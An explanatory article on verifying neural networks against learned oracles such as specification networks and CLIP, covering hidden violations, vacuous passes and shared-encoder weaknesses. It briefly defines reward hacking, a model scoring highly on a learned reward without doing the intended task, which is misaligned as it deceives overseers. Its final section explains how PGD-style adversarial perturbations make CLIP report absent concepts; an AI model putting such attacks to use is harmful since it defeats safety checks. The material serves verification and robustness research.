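# How a neural network can satisfy a specification written with CLIP or another learned model and still violate its meaning

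## What does it mean to check a network against a learned oracle?

Researchers in neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, try to prove that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. A proof needs an exact statement. Some properties can be stated exactly using arithmetic, such as "changing each pixel by at most one per cent does not change the answer". But nobody knows how to define "a stop sign is visible" in terms of pixels, so the rule "brake when a stop sign is visible" has no exact condition. Since 2022, researchers have handled such rules by running a second trained model on the same image and using its output to decide whether the condition holds.

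A *learned specification oracle* ("the oracle") is a trained model used to define a specification, and the *tested network* is the network whose behaviour the specification constrains. Like any trained model, the oracle is sometimes wrong, and a reader can't tell from a proof alone whether the oracle's answers it relies on are correct.

### Proving something about every input

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the general form of the problem. Take a network N, a set of permitted inputs (the pre-condition φ) and a set of acceptable outputs (the post-condition ψ). The task is to prove

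for every x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ

or else to produce a *counterexample*, an input that satisfies φ and gets an output outside ψ. Many verification programs work on the negation. They look for an x that satisfies φ while N(x) violates ψ, and if they can show that no such x exists, the property holds throughout the region. Ordinary testing cannot deliver this. A tester can attack the network with thousands of hostile inputs and find nothing, and a bad input may still sit in a spot that the attack missed.

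Much of the field's work concerns a single property, local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image it classifies correctly if it gives the same class to every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most some small ε. An input that breaks this property is an *adversarial example*, meaning an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. Robustness is easy to write down because the conditions on the input and the output are both inequalities between numbers, the first between pixels and the second between class scores. Properties are also easy to write down for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark that Brix and colleagues use as an example. Its inputs are the relative positions and headings of two aircraft, so "the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards us" is a range of values.

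A formula for a stop sign would have to cover, pixel by pixel, every position, angle, shape and colour in which one can appear. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) points out that anyone who could write such a formula would not need machine learning, because the formula would already be a stop sign detector. This argument is strong, and it applies to nearly everything one would want to mention in a requirement for a vision system, such as pedestrians, brake lights and tumours.

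### A second network inside the formula

Their answer is to train the detector after all and put it into the rule. Suppose the tested network f takes a picture from a car's front camera and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". A second network g, which Xie and colleagues call a specification network, takes the same picture and outputs "yes" if it detects a stop sign and "no" otherwise. The rule becomes

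if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

which is again a plain constraint on inputs and outputs, except that it now ranges over the outputs of two networks.

They designed a small language, NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), for rules of this kind. A NESAL property has a pre-condition on the inputs, a list of assignments that run the networks, and a post-condition on the results. In the stop sign case, the pre-condition requires that f and g receive the same image, the assignments store their outputs, and the post-condition is the if-then rule above.

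To check the property, Xie and colleagues translate both networks into logic. Every neuron v gets a real-valued variable X_v, along with a constraint that X_v must equal the neuron's activation function applied to the weighted sum of the variables in the layer before. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, the constraint splits into two linear cases: if the weighted sum Y is at most 0, then X_v = 0, and if Y is above 0, then X_v = Y. Joining the constraints for all neurons of f gives a formula φ_f that holds exactly when the variables describe a real run of f on some input. The same construction gives φ_g. A constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy

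pre-condition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ not(post-condition)

or, in the example, for a picture on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". If no solution exists, the property holds. If the solver finds one, the values of the input variables are the offending picture. (The theorem that records this in the paper has "satisfiable" at a point where the argument, and the paper's own account of the method, require "unsatisfiable".)

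After translation, g is just another set of constraints alongside those of f. Xie and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for building tools, because an existing solver needs little change. It also means that nothing in the query connects g's "yes" output with stop signs. That connection exists only in g's training data and in the minds of the people who wrote the rule.

An oracle can also define which inputs count as realistic. Solvers that search the whole input space tend to return counterexamples that look like random noise, which no camera would produce. Xie and colleagues therefore also use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which copies images like its training data well and others badly. Their property then becomes "if the distance between x and g(x) is at most ε, then P holds", where g(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x and P is the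 property they originally wanted to prove. The proof therefore covers only inputs that the autoencoder reproduces closely enough.

Developers could train the specification network g themselves or take it from a public repository, or a regulator or a certification body such as Germany's TÜV could supply it as a reference. Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train g on different data from f, and preferable to use a different architecture too, to avoid systematic errors. They say the framework requires "adequate" specification networks, but they do not say how good a network must be to qualify. Their prototype, an extension of the solver Marabou, proved some properties and found counterexamples to others on networks with at most about a hundred hidden neurons.

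### CLIP as a supply of concepts

A purpose-built detector for every condition is a lot of work, and it covers only the conditions that somebody thought of in advance. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use one general model instead. *CLIP* consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, and its developers trained the pair on images with captions so that an image and its matching caption get similar vectors. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

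cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. *Cosine similarity* is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths.

To get from captions to concepts, Mangal and colleagues fill the concept's name into several dozen caption templates ("a photo of a … object", "a blurry photo of a …", "a doodle of the …"), run all of them through the text encoder and take the average. This average is the *concept direction*. With n captions for the concept c,

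t_c = (1/n) · Σ text(captionᵢ)

and the score of concept c in an image x is

s_c(x) = cos(image(x), t_c)

Nobody has to label a single image for this, which is much of the attraction.

On top of the scores sits a specification language, Con_spec. It has two basic statements. One is that the tested network predicts a given class for x. The other, the strength predicate, is that one concept outscores another, so "wheels > ears" is true of x when s_wheels(x) > s_ears(x). "And", "or" and "not" combine these into larger formulas. The standard example is

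predict(truck) → wheels > ears

This formula requires wheels to score above ears whenever the network answers "truck", because ears belong to animals. Mangal and colleagues read such formulas as formal explanations, which check that the network answers "truck" for the right reasons. The language also allows rules that go from concepts to classes, such as requiring that an image with metal and wheels but no ears be classified as a truck or a car. An image "has" a concept if the concept outscores every other concept on a list, which in practice they restrict to concepts irrelevant to the image.

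The strength predicate only compares two concepts' scores, and one is nearly always higher, even when neither concept is in the picture. A photograph of an empty beach, for example, will satisfy either "wheels > ears" or "ears > wheels".

A Con_spec formula is true or false only given a classifier f, an input x, and a *concept representation map*, which assigns to each concept a function from images to numbers. A classifier satisfies the formula over a region B if the formula is true for every x in B. The map is a free parameter of the language, so it could use CLIP's scores or a specially trained network for each concept, as in the stop sign rule.

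### The alignment map

Checking f against CLIP in the manner of the previous approach would mean translating the whole of f and the whole of CLIP's image encoder into constraints, and Mangal and colleagues regard this as a major obstacle to scaling. They avoid it by splitting f in two. The encoder, enc, turns pixels into an internal vector, and the head turns that vector into class scores. Earlier work by Moayeri and colleagues had found that a simple function can carry the internal vectors of an ordinary vision network into CLIP's vector space. This *alignment map* is affine, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by a shift:

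r(u) = M u + d

Training picks the M and d that minimise the average of ‖M enc(x) + d − image(x)‖² over a set of images. The concept score then becomes

s_c(x) = cos(M enc(x) + d, t_c)

and CLIP's image encoder has dropped out of the formula.

What remains is surprisingly simple. When two concepts compete on the same image, both cosines have the length of the same image vector in the denominator, so it cancels. Write w and e for the directions of "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length 1, and u for the internal vector enc(x). Then

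wheels > ears exactly when (M u + d) · (w − e) > 0

This is a linear inequality in u, so it divides the space of internal vectors along a flat boundary. "Wheels" scores higher on one side and "ears" on the other. In the case study, the tested network is a ResNet18 with ten classes and a single linear layer as its head, so "the network predicts truck" is nine more linear inequalities, one for each other class. The region is a box in the 512-dimensional space of internal vectors. Each coordinate ranges from its lowest to its highest value on a chosen set of images. In a few seconds at most, the solver determines whether the box contains any point where the network predicts truck but "ears" scores higher than "wheels".

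However, r only approximates what CLIP would have computed. On test images, the map accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's image vectors (R² = 0.786). Mangal and colleagues show a picture of a plane that the ResNet classified as a ship and that CLIP, working from the pixels, classified correctly. When they applied the map to the ResNet's internal vector and classified the result with CLIP's text vectors, the answer was "ship". The mapped oracle repeated the tested network's mistake, which is unsurprising because its only information about the picture comes from that network's encoder. Xie and colleagues wanted the oracle and the tested network to be as separate as possible, but in this design the two share everything up to the last layer.

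### Which tools accept such properties

In 2022 Xie and colleagues had to modify Marabou before it could accept a query with two networks, partly because of file formats. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that the first version of VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, assumed one network with one input and one output. People who needed two networks merged them into a single file beforehand. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents a solver from reusing results about one copy of a network when it analyzes a second copy, and that the merged file differs from the one the deployed system runs.

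CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA-List, automates the merging. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user writes a property over several models in a high-level language, and the platform builds one computation graph that contains all the models and any arithmetic the property needs. It then passes the graph to any of nine existing provers, including Marabou, PyRAT, nnenum and α,β-CROWN. Users can therefore write and submit a rule that includes an oracle without changing the prover's code.

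Getting an answer is harder. One of their tests ran two networks in sequence with a one-hour limit. One prover reported that the property fails, and two ran out of time. Another test asked whether two networks with only five inputs give nearly equal outputs, and every prover ran out of time. The merging may be partly to blame, because it breaks the input into single numbers while the provers expect large arrays.

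The new version of VNN-LIB removes the need to merge networks, because a query can declare several of them. It can also constrain a network's hidden layers, where a Con_spec property applies. Adoption has been quick. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, every benchmark in the competition's regular track had a version in the new format. The tools could handle most of these versions and used the old format when they did not support a construct. The developers of PyRAT, which took third place, state that it now supports queries over multiple networks. Rules that contain an oracle are thus becoming standard inputs to verification tools, which makes it more important to understand what a positive answer means.

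### The written property and the intended property

Let C(x) stand for the real condition, for instance that a stop sign is visible in x. Let O(x) stand for the oracle's verdict on that condition and A(x) for the required behaviour, here that f outputs "decelerate". The people who wrote the rule meant

intended property: for every x in B, C(x) → A(x)

and the solver checks

written property: for every x in B, O(x) → A(x)

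The *written property* is the formula containing the oracle's outputs, and the *intended property* is the same formula with the real condition in place of those outputs. This also applies to a Con_spec formula such as the one about trucks, where the oracle appears after the arrow.

The written rule and the intended rule can disagree on a single image in two ways. Suppose a branch half covers a stop sign, g outputs "no", and the car drives on. The written rule holds because its "if" part is false, but the intended rule fails. Such an image is a *hidden violation*. Now suppose g outputs "yes" for a red advertisement and the car correctly drives on. This is a *spurious counterexample*, because the written rule fails only due to the oracle's error. The solver reports spurious counterexamples, so a developer can look at the image and dismiss them, but it does not report hidden violations. A property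 can also hold because its "if" part is false everywhere in the region, which is called a *vacuous pass*. For example, if g outputs "no" for every image in B, the car satisfies the written rule whatever it does.

In formal methods, a procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a false statement. Mangal and colleagues say that theirs is sound only relative to the meaning that the concept representation map assigns to each predicate. If the solver reports that predict(truck) → wheels > ears holds in a region, then the cosine for wheels is certain to exceed the cosine for ears for every internal vector in the region that the head classifies as a truck, leaving aside rounding errors. The proof does not establish whether the pictures show wheels. The same limit applies to the method of Xie and colleagues, who describe their specification networks as proxies for the semantic property but do not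 spell out this consequence.

What would it take to get from the written rule to the intended one? For the stop sign a single extra premise is enough:

for every x in B, C(x) → O(x)

If the oracle outputs "yes" whenever a stop sign is really there, then C(x) implies O(x), O(x) implies A(x) by the verified rule, and the intended property follows. But no verifier can prove this premise, because it contains C, which has no formula. Checking the oracle against a third network that stands for C would raise the same question about that network. Eventually somebody has to compare the oracle's outputs with human judgement on a finite number of images, which is the kind of evidence that verification was supposed to improve on.

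Mangal and colleagues argue that CLIP has learned from a vast number of captioned images and that larger successors should do better. They confine verification to concepts that CLIP represents well and validate the scores statistically on test images. They call all of this "strong assumptions" that make progress possible on a hard problem. This is a reasonable case for trying the method, but the evidence for the oracle is an average over ordinary photographs, which doesn't establish that the oracle is right at every point in the region the theorem covers.

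How much the mismatch matters depends on where the oracle makes errors and whether anything pushes the tested network towards them. Attackers can cause errors deliberately, with adversarial examples aimed at the oracle instead of the tested network. Other errors come from a *spurious cue*, a feature that often accompanies a concept and raises the oracle's score for it but is not part of it. For example, a road junction might raise the score for "stop sign". Either kind of error may do little harm as long as nobody has trained or chosen the tested network to satisfy the oracle. *Optimisation pressure* on the oracle is the degree to which people train or select networks or outputs for a high score from it.

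The best-known case of optimising against a learned model comes from reinforcement learning, where developers often train a *reward model* to predict human judgements and then train another model to maximise its output. *Reward hacking* occurs when the second model scores highly without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

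## How can a network pass the check and still do what the property was meant to forbid?

A learned oracle makes two kinds of error. It can output "no" when the condition holds (a *miss*), as with the stop sign behind a branch, or "yes" when the condition does not hold (a *false alarm*), as with the red advertisement. In a simple if-then rule, only one of these errors can hide a violation, while the other produces spurious counterexamples. Where the oracle appears in the formula determines which error has which effect.

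### Before the arrow or after it

With the stop sign rule, the solver looks for an image where O(x) is true and A(x) is false, but the people who wrote the rule care about images where C(x) is true and A(x) is false. These two sets differ only where O and C disagree. When the oracle is in the "if" part, a miss removes an image from the search and can hide a violation, while a false alarm adds an image and can produce a spurious counterexample.

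In the truck rule, predict(truck) → wheels > ears, the oracle comes after the arrow, so the solver looks for images that the network calls trucks but for which the oracle does not score wheels above ears. If the network wrongly calls a picture with no wheels a truck, and the oracle gives a false alarm by scoring wheels above ears, the search does not find the error. If the network correctly calls a picture a truck but the oracle misses the wheels, the search returns a spurious counterexample.

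| Position of the oracle | Error that hides violations | Error that produces spurious counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| "if" part | miss | false alarm |
| "then" part | false alarm | miss |

The word "not" reverses this. For example, a rule might require the answer "truck" or "car" for any image with metal and wheels but no ears. If the oracle wrongly detects ears on a truck, the "if" part becomes false, and the network can answer "frog" without breaking the rule. The false alarm hides a violation even though it occurs in the "if" part. In general, an error can hide a violation when it makes the formula easier to satisfy.

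A rule with many conditions in its "if" part can easily fail to apply when it should. In the language of Mangal and colleagues, an image "has" metal only if metal outscores every concept on a list of irrelevant ones. They use 18 concepts and count six as relevant to trucks, so for a picture of a truck to satisfy "has metal", metal must outscore the other twelve. If each comparison came out right 99 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the oracle would miss the metal on about 11 per cent of trucks (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). Adding "has wheels" and "does not have ears" as conditions creates more ways for the rule to fail to apply.

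Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder to keep the search among realistic images, and it is also an oracle in the "if" part. In their tests on handwritten digits, the counterexamples they show from the search with the autoencoder are recognisable digits, while none from the search without it looked close to one. But the rule no longer covers genuine images that the autoencoder copies badly, so the network can do anything on them and still pass the check. An autoencoder probably copies unusual images worst, such as a sign covered in snow, and the tested network is also likely to make mistakes on them.

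A formula can also fail to capture its intended meaning when the oracle makes no error. Xie and colleagues describe this property in English as requiring the network to classify realistic inputs correctly and with high confidence. The formula they checked requires that if the input is realistic and the network outputs class c, then its confidence exceeds a threshold. The formula doesn't mention the correct class, so an image of a seven that the network classifies as a three with high confidence satisfies it.

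### A thousand stop signs

The number of violations that stay hidden depends less on how often the oracle is wrong than on whether it is wrong on the same inputs as the tested network. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pictures with a stop sign. The oracle misses 30 of the signs, and the tested network fails to brake at 40. A failure to brake stays hidden if the oracle also missed that sign.

If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected overlap is

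1,000 × 0.03 × 0.04 = 1.2

The check can therefore expose about 38.8 of the 40 failures. Suppose the developers repair each failure it exposes and, for simplicity, that the repairs change nothing else. The car then fails at about one sign in a thousand, and the written rule holds in all of these remaining failures.

Now suppose that all 30 misses fall among the 40 failures. The check finds ten of the failures, the developers fix them, and the written rule again holds on every picture. But the car still drives past 30 stop signs in a thousand. Verification has lowered the failure rate from 4 to 3 per cent, and the developers get the same positive result as in the first case.

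Independence is hard to come by, even for networks that share nothing. Some signs are dark, distant or half covered, and these are hard for any model. Say that 100 of the 1,000 signs are hard and 900 are easy. The oracle misses 27 of the hard ones and 3 of the easy ones, and the tested network fails at 36 of the hard ones and 4 of the easy ones. The totals are still 30 and 40. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the expected overlap is

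27 × 36 / 100 + 3 × 4 / 900 ≈ 9.7

which is eight times the earlier figure. Training the oracle on different data, as Xie and colleagues recommend, should remove errors caused by, say, a mislabelled batch of training images. It can't make a covered sign easier to see.

| Case | Failures the check can expose | Failures that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No miss falls on a failure | 40 | 0 |
| Misses and failures are independent | 38.8 | 1.2 |
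| Independent within easy and within hard signs | 30.3 | 9.7 |
| Every miss falls on a failure | 10 | 30 |
| The oracle outputs "no" for all 1,000 signs | 0 | 40 |

In the first four rows, testing the oracle alone would show that it detects 97 per cent of signs, and testing the network alone would show that it brakes at 96 per cent of them. These two rates don't show how often both models are wrong on the same picture, so somebody has to run both on the same labelled pictures and count the shared errors.

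If the written rule holds on every picture, the car can fail only at signs that the oracle misses, so its failure rate cannot exceed the oracle's miss rate. In the example, this guarantees a failure rate of at most 3 per cent. The guarantee is weaker than "the car always brakes for stop signs", and it holds only for pictures drawn in the same way as the test set. If the developers train the car's network against the oracle, they may also push its failures towards the signs that the oracle misses.

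### Scores computed from the tested network's own vector

So far the oracle has taken the picture itself as input. In the design of Mangal and colleagues, the picture affects the concept scores only through enc(x), the tested network's internal vector. Two pictures with the same internal vector therefore get the same score on every concept. They also get the same class, because the network's head works from enc(x) alone.

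Mangal and colleagues prove that checking the whole network on a set of images is equivalent to checking only the head on the corresponding internal vectors. Two pictures with the same internal vector therefore satisfy the same formulas in their language. If one shows a truck and the other an empty road, and the network classifies both as "truck", then "wheels > ears" is either true of both or false of both. The same problem can arise when the vectors are only close together, because nearby vectors usually give similar scores.

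Besides the misclassified plane, Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a ship that the ResNet18 called a frog. CLIP called it a ship from the pixels and a frog from the mapped vector. Since class names can serve as concepts in Con_spec, one can write the rule

predict(frog) → frog > ship

Mangal and colleagues did not test this rule, but the answers they report determine whether it holds on the photograph. CLIP picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine with the image vector. "Frog" scored highest with the mapped vector, so the rule holds there, but "ship" scored highest with CLIP's own image vector, so the rule fails there. The photograph is therefore a hidden violation that an oracle working from the pixels would have exposed. In the stop sign example, such an oracle belongs near the row where every miss coincides with a failure, because the same defect in the encoder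 causes both errors.

The map's training adds a further weakness. Training minimises squared error, and at the minimum the map is also the best linear fit along each individual direction, including w − e, the difference between the directions of "wheels" and "ears". The mapped comparison of wheels and ears is therefore, at best, a linear guess at CLIP's comparison from the tested network's features. A good guess will use any feature that correlates with wheels. The training images come from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with human labels for attributes such as wheels and ears, and more than 70 per cent of its trucks are labelled "wheels". An internal feature that responds to trucks in general therefore predicts wheels fairly well, and the fit can give it weight even if it responds to nothing round.

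Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, introduced the map for vision encoders trained without captions. They fitted maps for encoders trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then classified images by comparing the mapped vectors with CLIP's text vectors. On a task with 17 broad categories, some encoders reached 85 per cent accuracy without having been trained on those categories. On reading digits, most encoders did only marginally better than chance, while CLIP itself did better but still performed poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since that is of little use for ImageNet. If they are right, a better map would not help, because an affine map can't add information that is missing from the encoder's vectors.

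For the attributes in RIVAL10, the mapped scores of a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.8, which means that in about four out of five random pairs, an image with an attribute scored higher for it than an image without it. Even so, when Moayeri and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the class from these scores, it was right 93.8 per cent of the time, close to the 94.5 per cent of a classifier that used the human attribute labels. This may be partly because 28 rough scores together carry a lot of information. But a score labelled "wheels" may also partly measure how much the picture resembles a truck or a car, as the argument about linear fits would lead one to expect.

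Mangal and colleagues present their formulas as explanations of the network's decisions, and for that purpose it is reasonable to compute the scores from the network's own vector. If the network classifies the ship as a frog because its encoder gave the ship a froglike vector, then that vector correctly describes what happened inside the network. The problem arises when someone uses the same formula as a safety requirement about what is in front of the camera. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, calls for correctness to rest on evidence that people can check independently of the model that generated a specification or program. A concept score computed from the tested network's own vector fails a similar requirement for independence.

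### A proof that accepts an empty road

A small constructed case shows how a valid proof and a plain mistake can go together. Suppose the encoder computes just two features, each between 0 and 1. The first, u₁, measures wheel shapes and the second, u₂, measures road surface. Suppose further that the alignment map and the text vectors give

margin of wheels over ears = 0.6·u₁ + 0.8·u₂

and that the network answers "truck" whenever u₂ ≥ 0.5. The rule predict(truck) → wheels > ears then requires the margin to be positive at every point where u₂ ≥ 0.5.

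Both coefficients are positive, so the margin is smallest when both features are as small as the condition allows, at u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 0.5. The margin there is 0.4, which is above zero, so the property holds for every internal vector that leads to the answer "truck". A solver would prove this immediately.

Suppose a photograph of an empty road has u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, and the network calls it a truck. The margin is 0.8, so the picture easily satisfies the rule. A photograph of a truck parked on grass with its wheels in full view might have u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.2, which gives a slightly smaller margin of 0.76. If the network fails to call this one a truck, that doesn't violate the rule either, because the rule applies only to pictures that the network labels "truck".

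A fit on photographs in which trucks usually stand on roads might produce the weight of 0.8 on road surface. An ordinary test on trucks would not reveal the problem, because most test pictures would lie near u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 1, where the margin is 1.4 and the answer "truck" is correct.

In this example, the encoder does record that the empty road has no wheel shapes, since u₁ = 0, so the fault lies in the weights. If the margin were u₁ alone, it would not be above zero at u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 0.5, and the solver would report that point as a counterexample. But if the encoder computed only u₂, no choice of weights could separate a road with a truck from a road without one. The developers would then need an oracle that takes the picture itself as input. Even that might not be enough, because CLIP can also give a high score to an absent concept when it works from the pixels.

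### Fifty proofs about traffic signs

The clearest published case of a suspicious pass comes from the first experiments with learned oracles. Xie and colleagues tested a simplified version of the stop sign rule:

if g(x) = 1, then f(x) = c

Here g detects a single class c, and f has to name the class. The experiments used ten classes of traffic sign from a German benchmark and the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, with five sets of networks trained for each class. On the digits, the solver found a counterexample in every check except one, which ran out of time. On the traffic signs, it proved the rule for every network, a total of fifty proofs by the paper's count of tasks.

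Xie and colleagues got this clean result without taking any steps in training to make the networks satisfy the rule. In a first version of the paper, from March 2022, they attributed it to the low resolution of the traffic sign images. In the published version, they write that they believe the rule was "vacuously true" because g did not detect the class at that resolution. They do not report checking whether g ever outputs 1, so the paper does not establish that the pass was vacuous.

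It is very likely correct, though, because the rule covered every possible combination of pixel values, including pure noise. For the rule to hold in any other way, f would have to answer c at every point where g outputs 1, throughout a 256-dimensional space, even though the two networks were trained separately. None of the digit checks that finished found such agreement. The traffic-sign detectors also had only three hidden layers of five neurons each, and the images measured 16 by 16 pixels. A network that has to pick out one type of sign among many can be right on most images by always outputting 0, and a network this small may never have learned anything better.

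If g outputs 0 everywhere, then every picture of a sign that f misclassifies is a hidden violation. This is the last row of the stop sign table, with "wrong class" in place of "does not brake". Xie and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the tested networks, but these had only 36 hidden neurons, so they very likely misclassify some real signs. The fifty proofs are probably compatible with ordinary classification errors.

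A vacuous pass is easy to detect. The solver can search for any input with g(x) = 1, which is a smaller query than the original because f drops out. If no such input exists, the pass is vacuous. If the solver finds one, it may still be noise, so it also helps to run g on labelled pictures of the sign and count how often it outputs 1. The case of the 30 missed signs is harder to detect because the oracle works on the other 970 and the "if" part is true most of the time.

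Xie and colleagues shrank the images to a low resolution to keep verification tractable, and Mangal and colleagues adopted the alignment map to keep CLIP's image encoder out of the query. Both choices made the check feasible but removed information that the oracle needed. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), all existing verifiers can still handle only relatively small networks, far smaller than a modern foundation model (a large general-purpose model, of which CLIP is an early example).

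### What the solver found for trucks and cars

Mangal and colleagues obtained few proofs. They wrote 522 comparisons such as "wheels > ears", each ranking a concept relevant to a class above an irrelevant one, and kept those that held on more than 95 per cent of the training images. For each of these, they computed the largest violation in a region, which is the greatest margin by which the irrelevant concept could outrank the relevant one while the network still predicted that class.

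The regions were boxes in the space of internal vectors. One box enclosed the vectors of all images that the network called trucks. A second used only images that the network classified correctly, and the violations were smaller there for every rule. Smaller boxes, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars, were drawn around groups of images from the same class that activated the network's neurons in similar ways. Violations in these boxes were smaller still, and they were zero for every rule in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes.

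Those three boxes each contained a single input, because the lower and upper limits were equal in all 512 coordinates. Proving a rule over a box therefore meant evaluating the rule once. Mangal and colleagues point this out and conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like the guarantees from local robustness proofs.

Many of the violations in larger boxes are also weak evidence about the network. Mangal and colleagues found that they were often due to noise in the region. A box drawn around a set of vectors also contains every mixture of their coordinates, such as the lowest value of one feature with the highest value of another, whether or not any photograph produces that mixture. The solver maximises a linear quantity over the part of the box where the network's output is "truck", and the maximum lies at a corner, so the solver tends to return the most extreme combinations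 in the region. A counterexample may therefore not correspond to any picture, although a proof over the whole box would still cover every picture whose vector lies inside it.

They also ran the check on CLIP itself, using its text vectors for the ten class names as the classifier and its text vectors for the concepts as the oracle. They centred each box on the average image vector of a class. Even when a box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation in each coordinate, the solver found a counterexample to every one of the 37 rules for trucks and 32 for cars. The largest violations grew from about 0.3 in these boxes to about 6 in boxes that extended two standard deviations. The rules failed even though the tested network and the oracle shared the same image vector, with no alignment map between them. Sharing a vector therefore does not guarantee a pass, but it makes a pass less informative.

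Before running the solver, Mangal and colleagues validated the concept scores on test images, but the rule of position shows a gap in their method. For each class, they measured how often its images satisfied the comparisons written for it, such as how often trucks satisfied "wheels > ears". The rates were consistently high for trucks, except in comparisons that involved the concept "text". This method measures misses, where a comparison fails on a picture that should satisfy it. But false alarms hide violations of a rule of the form predict(truck) → wheels > ears, because the scores then satisfy the comparison when the picture doesn't warrant it. An oracle that put wheels above ears on every picture would score perfectly on trucks. Animal classes whose pictures usually show ears would expose it, because the expected order there is the reverse. Pictures with neither wheels nor ears, such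 as the empty road, would not expose it, because no comparison between the two is expected of them.

After finding counterexamples throughout CLIP's boxes, Mangal and colleagues suggested checking a softer version of the strength predicate that would tolerate small violations. This would yield more proofs, but the predicate stands after the arrow in these rules, and relaxing it there has the same effect as giving the oracle more false alarms. Some of the counterexamples that disappear would be noise, but others could be pictures that the network calls trucks for the wrong reasons. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, a 2025 paper that builds on Mangal and colleagues' language, gives up proof and analyses the concept predicates statistically to locate faults and monitor a network while it runs.

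## How easily can CLIP be made to report a concept that is absent?

An attacker can cause mistakes almost at will in an oracle that works from the pixels, even though such an oracle does not copy the tested network's mistakes. In tests from 2025 and 2026, researchers changed each colour value by at most one or two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The accuracy of ordinary CLIP encoders on ImageNet pictures fell from between 60 and 78 per cent to about 1 per cent or zero.

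### Tilting a comparison

Take a photograph of a cat, for which CLIP should score "ears" above "wheels". Call the difference between the two scores the margin:

m(x) = s_wheels(x) − s_ears(x)

An attacker who wants "wheels > ears" to come out true looks for a change δ to the picture that solves

maximise m(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here i indexes the picture's colour values, three for each pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. The values lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 1/255 is one step on the scale that image files use.

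For small changes, the gradient gives the answer. Write gᵢ for the rate at which the margin rises as value i rises. Then

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σ gᵢ δᵢ

The attacker can maximise each term separately, by raising value i by ε where gᵢ is positive and lowering it by ε where gᵢ is negative. Every term then helps, nothing cancels, and the total gain is

ε · Σ |gᵢ|

CLIP encoders commonly take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 values. Suppose "ears" scores 0.25 on the cat and "wheels" scores 0.15, so that the margin is −0.10, and suppose the average size of gᵢ is 0.0002. With ε = 1/255, changing one value moves the margin by less than a millionth. Changing all of them in the favourable direction moves it by

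150,528 × 0.0002 / 255 ≈ 0.118

which lifts the margin to about +0.02. "Wheels" now outscores "ears", and a person still sees the same cat.

The attack depends on moving each value in the right direction. If each value moved up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the margin would typically shift by √150,528 × 0.0002 / 255 ≈ 0.0003, almost 400 times less than in the directed attack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that random noise of up to 4/255 left CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets almost unchanged, at 61.6 per cent with the noise and 61.5 without. A directed change of at most 1/255 cut it to 2.7 per cent.

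The gradient changes as the picture changes, so the estimate is reliable only for short steps. The standard attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), therefore computes the gradient, shifts every value slightly in the favourable direction, brings any value that is now more than ε from its original back within that limit, and repeats. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes both PGD and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, as standard.

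### How far accuracy falls

Most measurements come from classification, where each class has one caption, such as "a photo of a truck". The attacker uses the gradient to lower the correct caption's score relative to the others. When the attack succeeds, CLIP both misses the class that is present and reports one that is absent.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger CLIP encoder under the same attack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests three large encoders with two of the attacks in AutoAttack. The letters B, L, H and g in the encoders' names indicate size, in increasing order.

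| Source | Encoder | Pictures | Attack and ε | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | CLIP | ImageNet | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| Xing and colleagues | CLIP | 16 datasets | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| Xing and colleagues | CLIP | 16 datasets | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 61.5% | 0.09% |
| *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* | CLIP-B/32 | general objects | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 76.7% | 4.0% |
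| *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* | CLIP-L/14 | general objects | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 83.7% | 4.0% |
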